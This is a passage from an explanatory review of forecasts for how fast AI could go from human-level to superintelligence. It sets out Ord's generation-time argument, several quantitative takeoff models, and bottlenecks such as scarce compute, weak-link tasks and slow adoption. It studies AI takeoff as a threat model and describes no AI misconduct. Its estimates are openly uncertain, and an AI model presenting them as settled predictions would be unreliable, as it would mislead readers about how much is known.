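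r alone isn't enough to calculate these durations, because p exceeds 1 by β × (r − 1), which also depends on β. For example, r is 1.4 both when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.28 and β is 0.2, but the ten doublings take 35 months in the first case and 47 in the second. Someone who mistook 1.4 for Ord's r and used it as the exponent would get 23 months.

Progress can also be fast for a while below the threshold. In one case Eth and Davidson consider, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the AI still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year before progress slows substantially. They think that gain is very roughly how much the best AI systems now improve in a year with the help of more and better hardware. If r were 3 instead, the next four doublings after the first month would take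 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

With λ at 0.7, the equation implies that a million times as much labour makes research about 16,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about half an hour. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. He says that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify a change, make it and test it, probably several times over.

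Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools can raise it. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, for instance, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents could do the same for AI research. What happens to the feedback loop depends on how quickly these tools improve:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the workforce, the standard result holds.
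- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This weakens the inference from past data. Human research teams have grown slowly, so Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the main constraint. An r above 1 under those conditions doesn't show that a workforce growing a thousandfold in a few years would find enough separate things to do. An r below 1 is more informative, because the loop then doesn't explode in his model either.

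### More copies or better minds?

What the equation measures is very different from what people mean by superintelligence. If A is efficiency, a thousandfold increase in it gives a company a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord says such a model describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do both. But he points out that nobody who uses this model has modelled the growth of intelligence.

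Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two kinds of AI progress separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, as they would if only the total amount of research labour mattered.

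In his model, suppose a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. A software intelligence explosion then requires both of these to be greater than 1:

λη/β and λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency condition is the earlier threshold, with η allowing efficiency to grow faster or slower than the technology as a whole. The capability condition is new and contains σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Fast progress on one condition can't compensate for failing the other.

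If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total research output. With Tadepalli's value of σ, 0.61, an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, even if the company could run unlimited copies of it. If it could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks, and it runs out of AI labour.

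Eth and Davidson avoid the problem of units by counting any improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much to research output as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This lets a single equation cover both kinds of progress. But their method doesn't give the number of doublings between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is needed to turn a doubling time into an interval. Ord suspects that for some abilities no number of doublings would be enough. Much of AI companies' recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not produce an AI that excels at tasks with no clear way to score the answer.

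### Ord's argument about rounds

In the standard equation, each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Ord's main objection is that real feedback takes time. An AI system has to design a successor, and people or machines have to train and test it before it can start work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time".

He compares it to a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but the sound has to travel back to the microphone before each increase. If the microphone and loudspeaker were 30 metres apart, the volume would go up in steps of about a tenth of a second. The steps rarely matter for sound, but in AI development they can last months or years.

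A vertical asymptote is much harder to reach if the AI improves in discrete rounds, because infinitely many rounds would have to finish before a fixed date. If every round takes three months, only four fit in a year. Each can multiply the AI's ability by an enormous number, but the result after four finite multiplications is still finite. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum, such as a week or an hour.

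Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and jointly sufficient for this. One, the "Zeno condition", is that the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Solomonoff's series meets it. A series in which the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on) does not, because the times shrink too slowly. Ten generations take about 35 months, a thousand take about 90, and the total keeps rising without limit.

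The "boundlessness condition" requires that ability eventually pass every finite level. This is much easier to satisfy, since adding the same amount each round is enough. Even additions that shrink each round can be enough, if they don't shrink too fast.

Neither condition can make up for the other. Ord describes a loop in which each round multiplies A by 2^A, which is extremely fast improvement, and the nth round takes 1/n units of time. This loop has no asymptote. If the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 units, there is an asymptote even if the round adds only 1/n to A. Whether there is an asymptote therefore depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter, and hardly on the size of the improvements.

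Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and improving the main training stage of a large model takes months. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, but repeating this without changing the underlying model would probably stop helping quite soon. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

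He sketches what might happen if there is a minimum generation time. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the generations are about as short as they can be, growth continues at a high but constant rate. Eventually the AI approaches some limit, perhaps of its hardware, training data or general approach, and progress levels off.

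For the rate to be constant in the third of these stages, each round must improve the AI by the same percentage, in addition to there being a minimum generation time. Ord finds this quite plausible. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear. If the percentage gains increased from round to round, growth would keep accelerating, though still without an asymptote. Li and colleagues find this last pattern when they add a fixed delay to the standard model with r above 1. The total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of about r during each delay, so with an r of 1.4 and a three-month delay, it would rise by about 40% every three months.

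The minimum generation time rules out reaching infinite capability in a finite time, but whether progress slows to a steady rate depends on how much each round of improvement achieves. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His mathematical argument supports the weaker conclusion that the most extreme kind of explosion is harder to get than the standard equation suggests.

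### A fast transition without an asymptote

Superintelligence is a finite level of ability on any definition, so the length of the interval depends on how quickly AI reaches that level, not on how it improves afterwards.

The interval can be long even if growth has an asymptote. If p is 1.01 and the first doubling takes six months, the standard equation reaches infinity after about 72 years. The first ten doublings take 58 months, compared with 60 months under ordinary exponential growth.

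Growth can be fast without an asymptote. Ord gives the example of an AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the AI's ability would never become infinite, but after twelve months it would be about 310 times as good on whatever scale the percentages referred to.

A minimum generation time may also take effect too late to matter. Suppose every round doubles efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later round is 20% shorter. Without a minimum, ten rounds take 26.8 months, and the total never exceeds 30 months however many rounds follow. If no round can take less than a month, the ten rounds take 27.0 months, a delay of about six days. Efficiency then keeps doubling every month, which is a growth of about 4,000-fold a year, compared with fourfold a year at the beginning. With a three-month minimum, however, the ten rounds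 take 36 months.

For this reason Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on everything the loop does later. Estimating the interval is slightly easier, because it only requires knowing how the loop behaves up to superintelligence.

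Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast even if it sped up only once. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. A transition from human-level AI to superintelligence that would have taken human researchers twenty years would take two.

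## What intervals do the quantitative models give?

Calculating the interval from the growth equation requires a starting speed, a value for r and a distance from human-level AI to superintelligence. Four models published between 2023 and 2025 use values based partly on data and partly on guesswork. Most of their central estimates range from about one to three years, although they cover different stretches of progress.

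### Davidson's model of the approach to human-level AI

In 2023 Tom Davidson wrote a draft report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His model estimates the time between AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AGI, which he defined as AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. A task counts once AI could do it without much trouble, even if no employer has switched to using AI for it.

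The central quantity is "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Halving the computing power an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10,000 times fewer.

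Takeoff in this model is the time the largest training runs take to grow by that factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, this takes 5.7 years, and if it grows a hundredfold a year, two years. Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold and could reach a hundredfold. The growth comes from higher spending, better chips and better algorithms, and AI does an increasing share of the research on chips and algorithms. In his simulations, this help from AI made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

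The table shows his probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. He warned that they were not robust.

| What the 20% and 100% refer to | Operations needed to train AGI | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 10^36 | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AI research and development only | 10^36 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 10^31 | 40% | 70% | 90% |

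Takeoff looks slower in the second row because the interval starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to take over AI research before it took over the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, it would be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would already be fast.

The amount of computing power needed to train AGI makes a large difference to the length of takeoff. If it is enormous, companies will already be using a large share of the world's chips before they get close to AGI, and chip designers may be near the limits of current technology, so the remaining progress would be slower. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless training AGI took at least 10^38 operations.

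He was also unsure about the factor of 10,000. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training an AI model three times larger on three times more data takes only about ten times the computing power. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of human tasks, the factor might be as small as ten. But it could be large if AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others, as it seems to be. AI might do the fifth of tasks that benefit most from memory and have easily checked answers long before it can do the rest.

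The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model, with his settings, originally put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in effective compute would probably also shorten the takeoff it predicts.

This takeoff ends at human-level AI, where the interval to superintelligence begins. For that interval, Davidson gave only a separate best guess of less than a year, unless humanity chooses to go slower, which he thought it definitely should. He based this guess mainly on the vast amount of AI labour that would be available for AI research once AGI existed. The simulation can run beyond full automation, but the AI Futures Project points out that he never claimed it modelled that period well. His guess therefore has much less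 modelling behind it than the distribution in the table.

### AI 2027 and the years humans would need

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating computer programming to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) present the research behind that timeline in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*. They divided the progress into three gaps and estimated how long human researchers would need to close each one without help from AI, and how much faster AI would make the work.

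The first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which does the programming in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. A "superhuman AI researcher" does the same for all of AI research. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is vastly better at AI research than any person. Artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland used "vastly" to mean that the AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

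| Milestone | Human-only time to the next one (80% range) | Speed-up of software progress | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 times | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | | 2,000 times | April 2028 |

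Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of the first gap, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, illustrates their method. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They gave a 25% chance that it would only need new training exercises, which human engineers could build in about two years. The other two cases, at 30% each and about five years each, were that the training would also need much more computing power, or that progress would require solving an open scientific problem. They summarised the last three cases as a median of four years.

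Four years of work takes almost ten months at five times human speed and about two months at 25 times. The speed-up rises from 5 to 25 as the AI improves. If it rises at a steady percentage rate, it averages about 12, and the work takes a little under four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which includes the 15% chance of no gap, gave a median of 0.3 years. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a longer combined estimate of 0.55 years.

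Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that programming speed would increase about a hundredfold. The factor of five is much smaller because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. For the later speed-ups, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied heavily on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

The median human-only times for the three gaps add up to 118 years of research, but in the median forecast, crossing all three takes about 13 months. The forecast assumes that nobody increases the computing power used for training. Its 80% range runs from June 2027, three months after the start, to some time after 2100. The human-only times for the later gaps account for much of that width, since a million years of work would still take 500 years at 2,000 times human speed.

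In an interview (Filan, 2026, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), Lifland called these human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know even how to ask about them. AI researchers have some idea how much their work would suffer with a tenth of the computing power, but nobody has experience of spending 95 years turning a superintelligent researcher into a general superintelligence.

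The blogger titotal wrote the best-known critique of the *AI 2027* forecasts. It mostly concerned a companion model of when the superhuman coder would arrive, but it also questioned the value of this kind of forecasting. Lifland told Filan that he had accepted some of the specific objections and changed the model in response, but disagreed with nearly all of the argument that such work has little value. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to the takeoff forecast admitting that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They defended this as unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

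The companion model mistakenly assumed that AI that doubles the speed of research would double the rate of progress indefinitely, although improvements get harder to find. Dividing by the speed-up in the takeoff forecast is easy to confuse with this mistake, but it is legitimate because the forecast compares people and AI working on the same problem at the same stage. The human-only years should already account for the growing difficulty, which is one reason they rise from 4 to 19 to 95, though the result depends on how accurate those numbers are.

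### How many years of progress fit into one?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how much progress, measured in years at the recent rate, would fit into a single year once AI did all the research at an AI company. They gave about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth and about a 20% chance of more than ten. This approach didn't require them to say how far away superintelligence is.

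They start counting when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and they assume that computing power stays fixed from then on. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. Counting doublings as Eth and Davidson do, they assume that software has recently doubled every three months. Three years of overall progress therefore requires 24 doublings, and ten years requires 80.

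The most direct input is the initial speed-up, which ranges from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. At 8 times the recent pace, the first doubling takes 11 days. If the pace stayed there, 24 doublings would take nine months. Fitting 80 doublings into a year would require software progress to average 20 times its recent pace, which is why ten years of progress in one year is so much less likely than three.

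Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8 times is lower than most of their evidence suggested. Five researchers' estimates of the overall speed-up correspond to about 10 times for software, or 28 times when they considered each source of speed separately. A simple economic calculation gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems will have made the easy improvements by then.

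Their second input is r, the returns to research, which determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after the initial jump. They began with an estimate of 1.4 by the research organisation Epoch, from the history of image-recognition software, and adjusted it five times:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning.
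- They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger hardware, which has allowed them to discover methods that only work at a new scale.
- They subtracted 0.5 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

This leaves a median of 1.2, only just above the threshold of 1. Any one of these adjustments could easily be off by enough to put the median below 1. They allowed for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates.

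The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimated that people learn with about 10,000 times less computation than it would take to train the first AI able to automate AI research. An ideal learner could beat a person, for example with better teaching material or several thousand years of study. Altogether they allowed for between 6 and 16 further tenfold improvements, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, and called the remaining uncertainty massive.

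They also assumed that r falls steadily as software approaches the limit and reaches zero there. With a starting value of 1.2 and room for 11 tenfold improvements, r drops below 1 after about two of them, and the explosion starts to slow with most of the possible improvement still ahead.

The last input measures how much efficiency research loses when many AI systems work in parallel on a fixed supply of computing power. At the median setting, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. The input affects how sharply progress accelerates or slows down, but Davidson and Houlden considered it less important than the other three.

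Of the four, the initial speed-up has the simplest effect on the timing. Halving it doubles the time the whole process takes. Fitting ten years of progress into one year also requires distant limits and an r that stays high until software gets near them. Davidson and Houlden thought it unlikely that both conditions hold.

They also tried a version in which AI gradually speeds up research before taking it over completely. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. They say their general conclusion still holds, which is fair for the three-year figure, but the ten-year figure is clearly less stable.

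Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They assume that progress follows smooth trends, so the model excludes both a radically new kind of AI and a point at which current methods stop working. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the AI is safe. Their assumption that the company gets no new chips makes their estimates conservative.

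Getting an interval from this model requires deciding how many years of progress superintelligence would take. Drawing on an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden reckon that six years' progress could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million that think four times as fast. Each would lead the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert leads a median one. That would exceed Kokotajlo and Lifland's standard for a superintelligent AI researcher. The probability of six years' progress in one year must lie between 20% and 60%, so if Greenblatt is right, this is roughly the chance of going from automated AI research to superintelligent AI researchers within a year. Superintelligence in every other field could take longer.

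By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

### From automated coders to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced their method in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced *AI 2027*, released a model that runs from the present day to superintelligence. Its takeoff starts with an "automated coder", which could replace a leading AI company's whole programming staff. This is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, which had to match a staff of top programmers 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast. The end point is still superintelligence with twice the best human's lead at virtually all cognitive tasks.

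The model no longer uses human-only years. Its main inputs are programming labour, a growing supply of computing power, and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Programming matters less and less after the automated coder arrives, because even a company with unlimited programmers has limited computing power for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so the group expects any very fast takeoff to come mainly from improvements in taste.

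Whether that happens depends on two numbers, which Lifland explained to Filan. One is how much a tenfold improvement in software efficiency increases research effort by improving the AI's taste. The other is how much the stock of past research must grow to produce the next tenfold improvement. With the model's median settings, research effort grows about 1.8-fold, but the stock must grow about 2.1-fold. Taste alone therefore can't keep progress accelerating in the median case, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before.

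In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about eight months with the *AI 2027* ratio and 22 months with the new ratio. The new median is uncertain, though. In 38% of the simulations that the AI Futures Project ran with Lifland's settings, better taste was enough to make successive doublings faster.

There is little evidence on research taste. The group surveyed people about how much more value the best researchers at AI companies get from an experiment than the median researcher does. It then looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range of ability in other fields, and assumed that research taste would be similar. Lifland told Filan that, at least publicly, hardly anyone has studied how fast AI improves at research taste.

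With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years, with a median of about five years. He then raised the two probabilities to 30% and 60% on his own judgement, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could provide more computing power within a few years. His own median was two years, and he told Filan that his 80th percentile was probably ten years or a bit more.

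Kokotajlo also adjusted the model's output towards a faster takeoff, and his median was about a year and a half. He trusted the model less on how long takeoff would last than on when the automated coder would arrive. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than better measurements of the inputs.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote drafts of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, gives a slower estimate without using a model. On Astral Codex Ten he declined to say how fast AI would improve itself, but he estimated what he calls the "superhuman gap". It starts when AI reaches his definition of AGI and ends when AI clearly surpasses even the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% for less than four years and 75% for less than ten. His median is twice as long as Lifland's, even though his starting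 milestone is probably harder to reach than an automated coder, which would normally make the gap shorter.

A Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each uncertain input at random thousands of times, can also make a forecast look better founded than it is. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, criticises the AI Futures Model as complex and very sensitive to one assumption. METR counted 33 parameters in that model, compared with eight in the simpler alternative. One of the 33 concerns whether each doubling in the length of programming task that AI can handle is easier than the last. Changing it could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

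This criticism is about the date of the automated coder, but it matters somewhat for the interval too. In the model, an earlier automated coder tends to come with a faster takeoff, because some of the same inputs speed up research both before and after it. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, since if automated coders arrive late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

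### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. After seeing how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 performed, Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year.

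The length of takeoff hardly changed. The median dates for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. Small changes to Kokotajlo's inputs made his takeoff only slightly faster. An impressive new programming model is strong evidence about when AI will automate programming, but much weaker evidence about what happens after that.

Later in 2026 the group added simulated training runs to its model, which had let better software take effect without anyone training a new AI to use it. The change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It is close to Ord's point that every round of improvement takes time. Early results from an unpublished test of research taste pointed toward faster takeoff, persuading Lifland that AI's taste was improving a little faster than he had assumed.

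The same update added forecasts by a third author, Brendan Halstead. He was concerned that a tidy mathematical model would miss delays between the many steps of real research, so he gave a 25% chance that such delays would prevent AI from advancing from the automated coder to the level of top experts in less than six months.

### The four models side by side

The four models use different methods but are not fully independent. Davidson worked on two of them, and Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the other two. Lifland also reviewed Davidson and Houlden's paper, and he told Filan that the AI Futures Model handles diminishing returns in much the same way as Davidson's 2023 model. In all four models, takeoff could plausibly take a year or two, but this is weaker evidence than if four separate teams had reached the same result.

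The results also can't be averaged, because the intervals end at different points. The median of three years from Davidson's 2023 model is for an interval that ends at human-level AI, while Lifland's median of two years is for one that ends at superintelligence.

| Model | Start | End | Does computing power grow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% of them (AGI) | Yes | Median about 3 years; 25% under 1 year |
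| Davidson, 2023, separate guess | AGI | AI far beyond humans at about 100% of cognitive tasks | Not modelled | Under 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | No | Median about 1 year; 80% range from 3 months to more than 70 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | AI replaces every researcher at an AI company | No fixed milestone | No | About 60% for over 3 years of progress in 1 year; about 20% for over 10 |
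| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Yes | Lifland: median 2 years, 30% under 1 year; Kokotajlo: median about 1.5 years |

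## What could keep the interval long, and what do measurements show so far?

In most models with short intervals, progress speeds up once AI can do research, because its owners then have an enormous supply of research labour. But research also needs chips for experiments and people to do the tasks AI still can't. If either stays scarce, adding more AI researchers will achieve less and less.

### Too few chips for experiments

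AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting to use them.

How much a shortage of computing power would slow research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, adding labour can keep research output growing on a fixed supply of chips. If it's below 1, output has a ceiling. For example, if σ is 0.5 and labour and computing power start out equally important, unlimited labour would only double research output.

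In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derived the conditions for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the returns to research, r, must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If that were true, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 therefore more or less rules out an explosion with a fixed supply of chips.

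One study estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that decade. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, one can probably replace the other. The estimate was 2.58, which means that a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. If σ is that high, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

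However, the companies were also building larger models. Methods that worked for GPT-2 might not work for GPT-4, so researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and these keep getting more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

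It's hard to choose between these estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but both could be wrong if it changed much over the decade. Whitfill and Wu also describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but in one check, a different way of calculating computing prices reduced the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

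AI systems doing research might get around the shortage by choosing experiments better, or by predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this changes the conditions for an explosion only if AI keeps getting better at these tasks. A fixed advantage over people, even a big one, only speeds up research.

The supply of chips is also growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI can bring in revenue that pays for more chips. The added chips would relieve the shortage, but the speed of progress would then depend partly on how fast people can build chip factories and data centres.

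Another difficulty is that better algorithms may need more chips to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but Tadepalli calculates that only a gain of about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more as training runs get larger.

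Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example where AI capability equals T × min(A, T), with T as training compute and A as the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A further has no effect unless training compute also increases.

They also suggest a more optimistic explanation of the historical pattern. Researchers knew that training runs would keep growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size. If they could no longer get more chips, they might find such methods.

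### Tasks that AI can't do

Some economists think the weakest link in production limits total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every task is essential, so if machines did nine tasks out of ten instantly and for free, the tenth would still limit output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

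Jones and Tonetti first applied this model to the past. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs, so the economy gains mainly by moving tasks from people to machines. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of later productivity growth in American private business would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's research tool to work out which tasks industries had automated and when. They call this measurement "heroic", and readers probably shouldn't rely much on the exact percentage.

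In their simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until around 2060. Automation helps people find new ideas, which lead to more automation, but the biggest gains come only when the last few tasks are automated.

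The most obvious objection is that AI might automate those tasks much sooner. In a blog reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor calls much of Jones's view sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario gives 13%. They disagree partly about how quickly AI will automate the remaining tasks, which a model calibrated on the past can't settle.

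These figures describe growth in the whole economy, not progress in AI, but weak links can hold back AI research too. If AI writes flawless code but picks poor experiments, people will still have to pick the experiments, and that will limit progress.

How much weak links lengthen the interval depends on where it starts. In the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so no weak links remain at that point. Many could remain if the interval starts at weak AGI, or at an AI that can only replace programmers. With a demanding definition of human-level AI, weak links are mainly a reason to expect it later, and they have little bearing on how long superintelligence will take after that.

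### Slow experiments and slow adoption

Some work takes time no matter how clever the workers are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, mostly argues for fast progress. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade, because total AI thinking is growing more than 500 times faster than total human thinking. But they think that while mathematics and computer science could speed up a great deal, drug development and particle physics would speed up less because they need slow or expensive experiments.

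Slow physical experiments would delay superintelligence in Metaculus's sense more than in Bostrom's, because Metaculus's definition includes physical skills, while an AI company could pursue Bostrom's kind largely on its own computers.

Institutions can be slow too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to technology advancing at its normal rate while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even if an AI designed a vaccine in an hour, it would have to wait for regulators to meet and approve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators took almost a month after the final trial results for a COVID vaccine to hold a key approval meeting, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice.

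The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

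Slow adoption seems a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its abilities. It's a weaker reason to expect a long interval, because AI companies can use their own systems straight away. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Slow adoption could still hold AI back if it has to learn some skills from real use, or if companies need revenue from customers to pay for the next generation of chips.

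Anthropic also reports that its AI model Claude spends about 80% of session time waiting for a person. In an hour-long session, that is 48 minutes of waiting and 12 minutes of work. Making Claude twice as fast would save only 6 minutes, while removing the waiting would save 48. Waiting for people therefore slows progress considerably for now, and the company has a strong incentive to eliminate the wait.

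Public opposition could be harder to remove. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would matter most if computing power is the main bottleneck.

### Thorstad's doubts about an explosion

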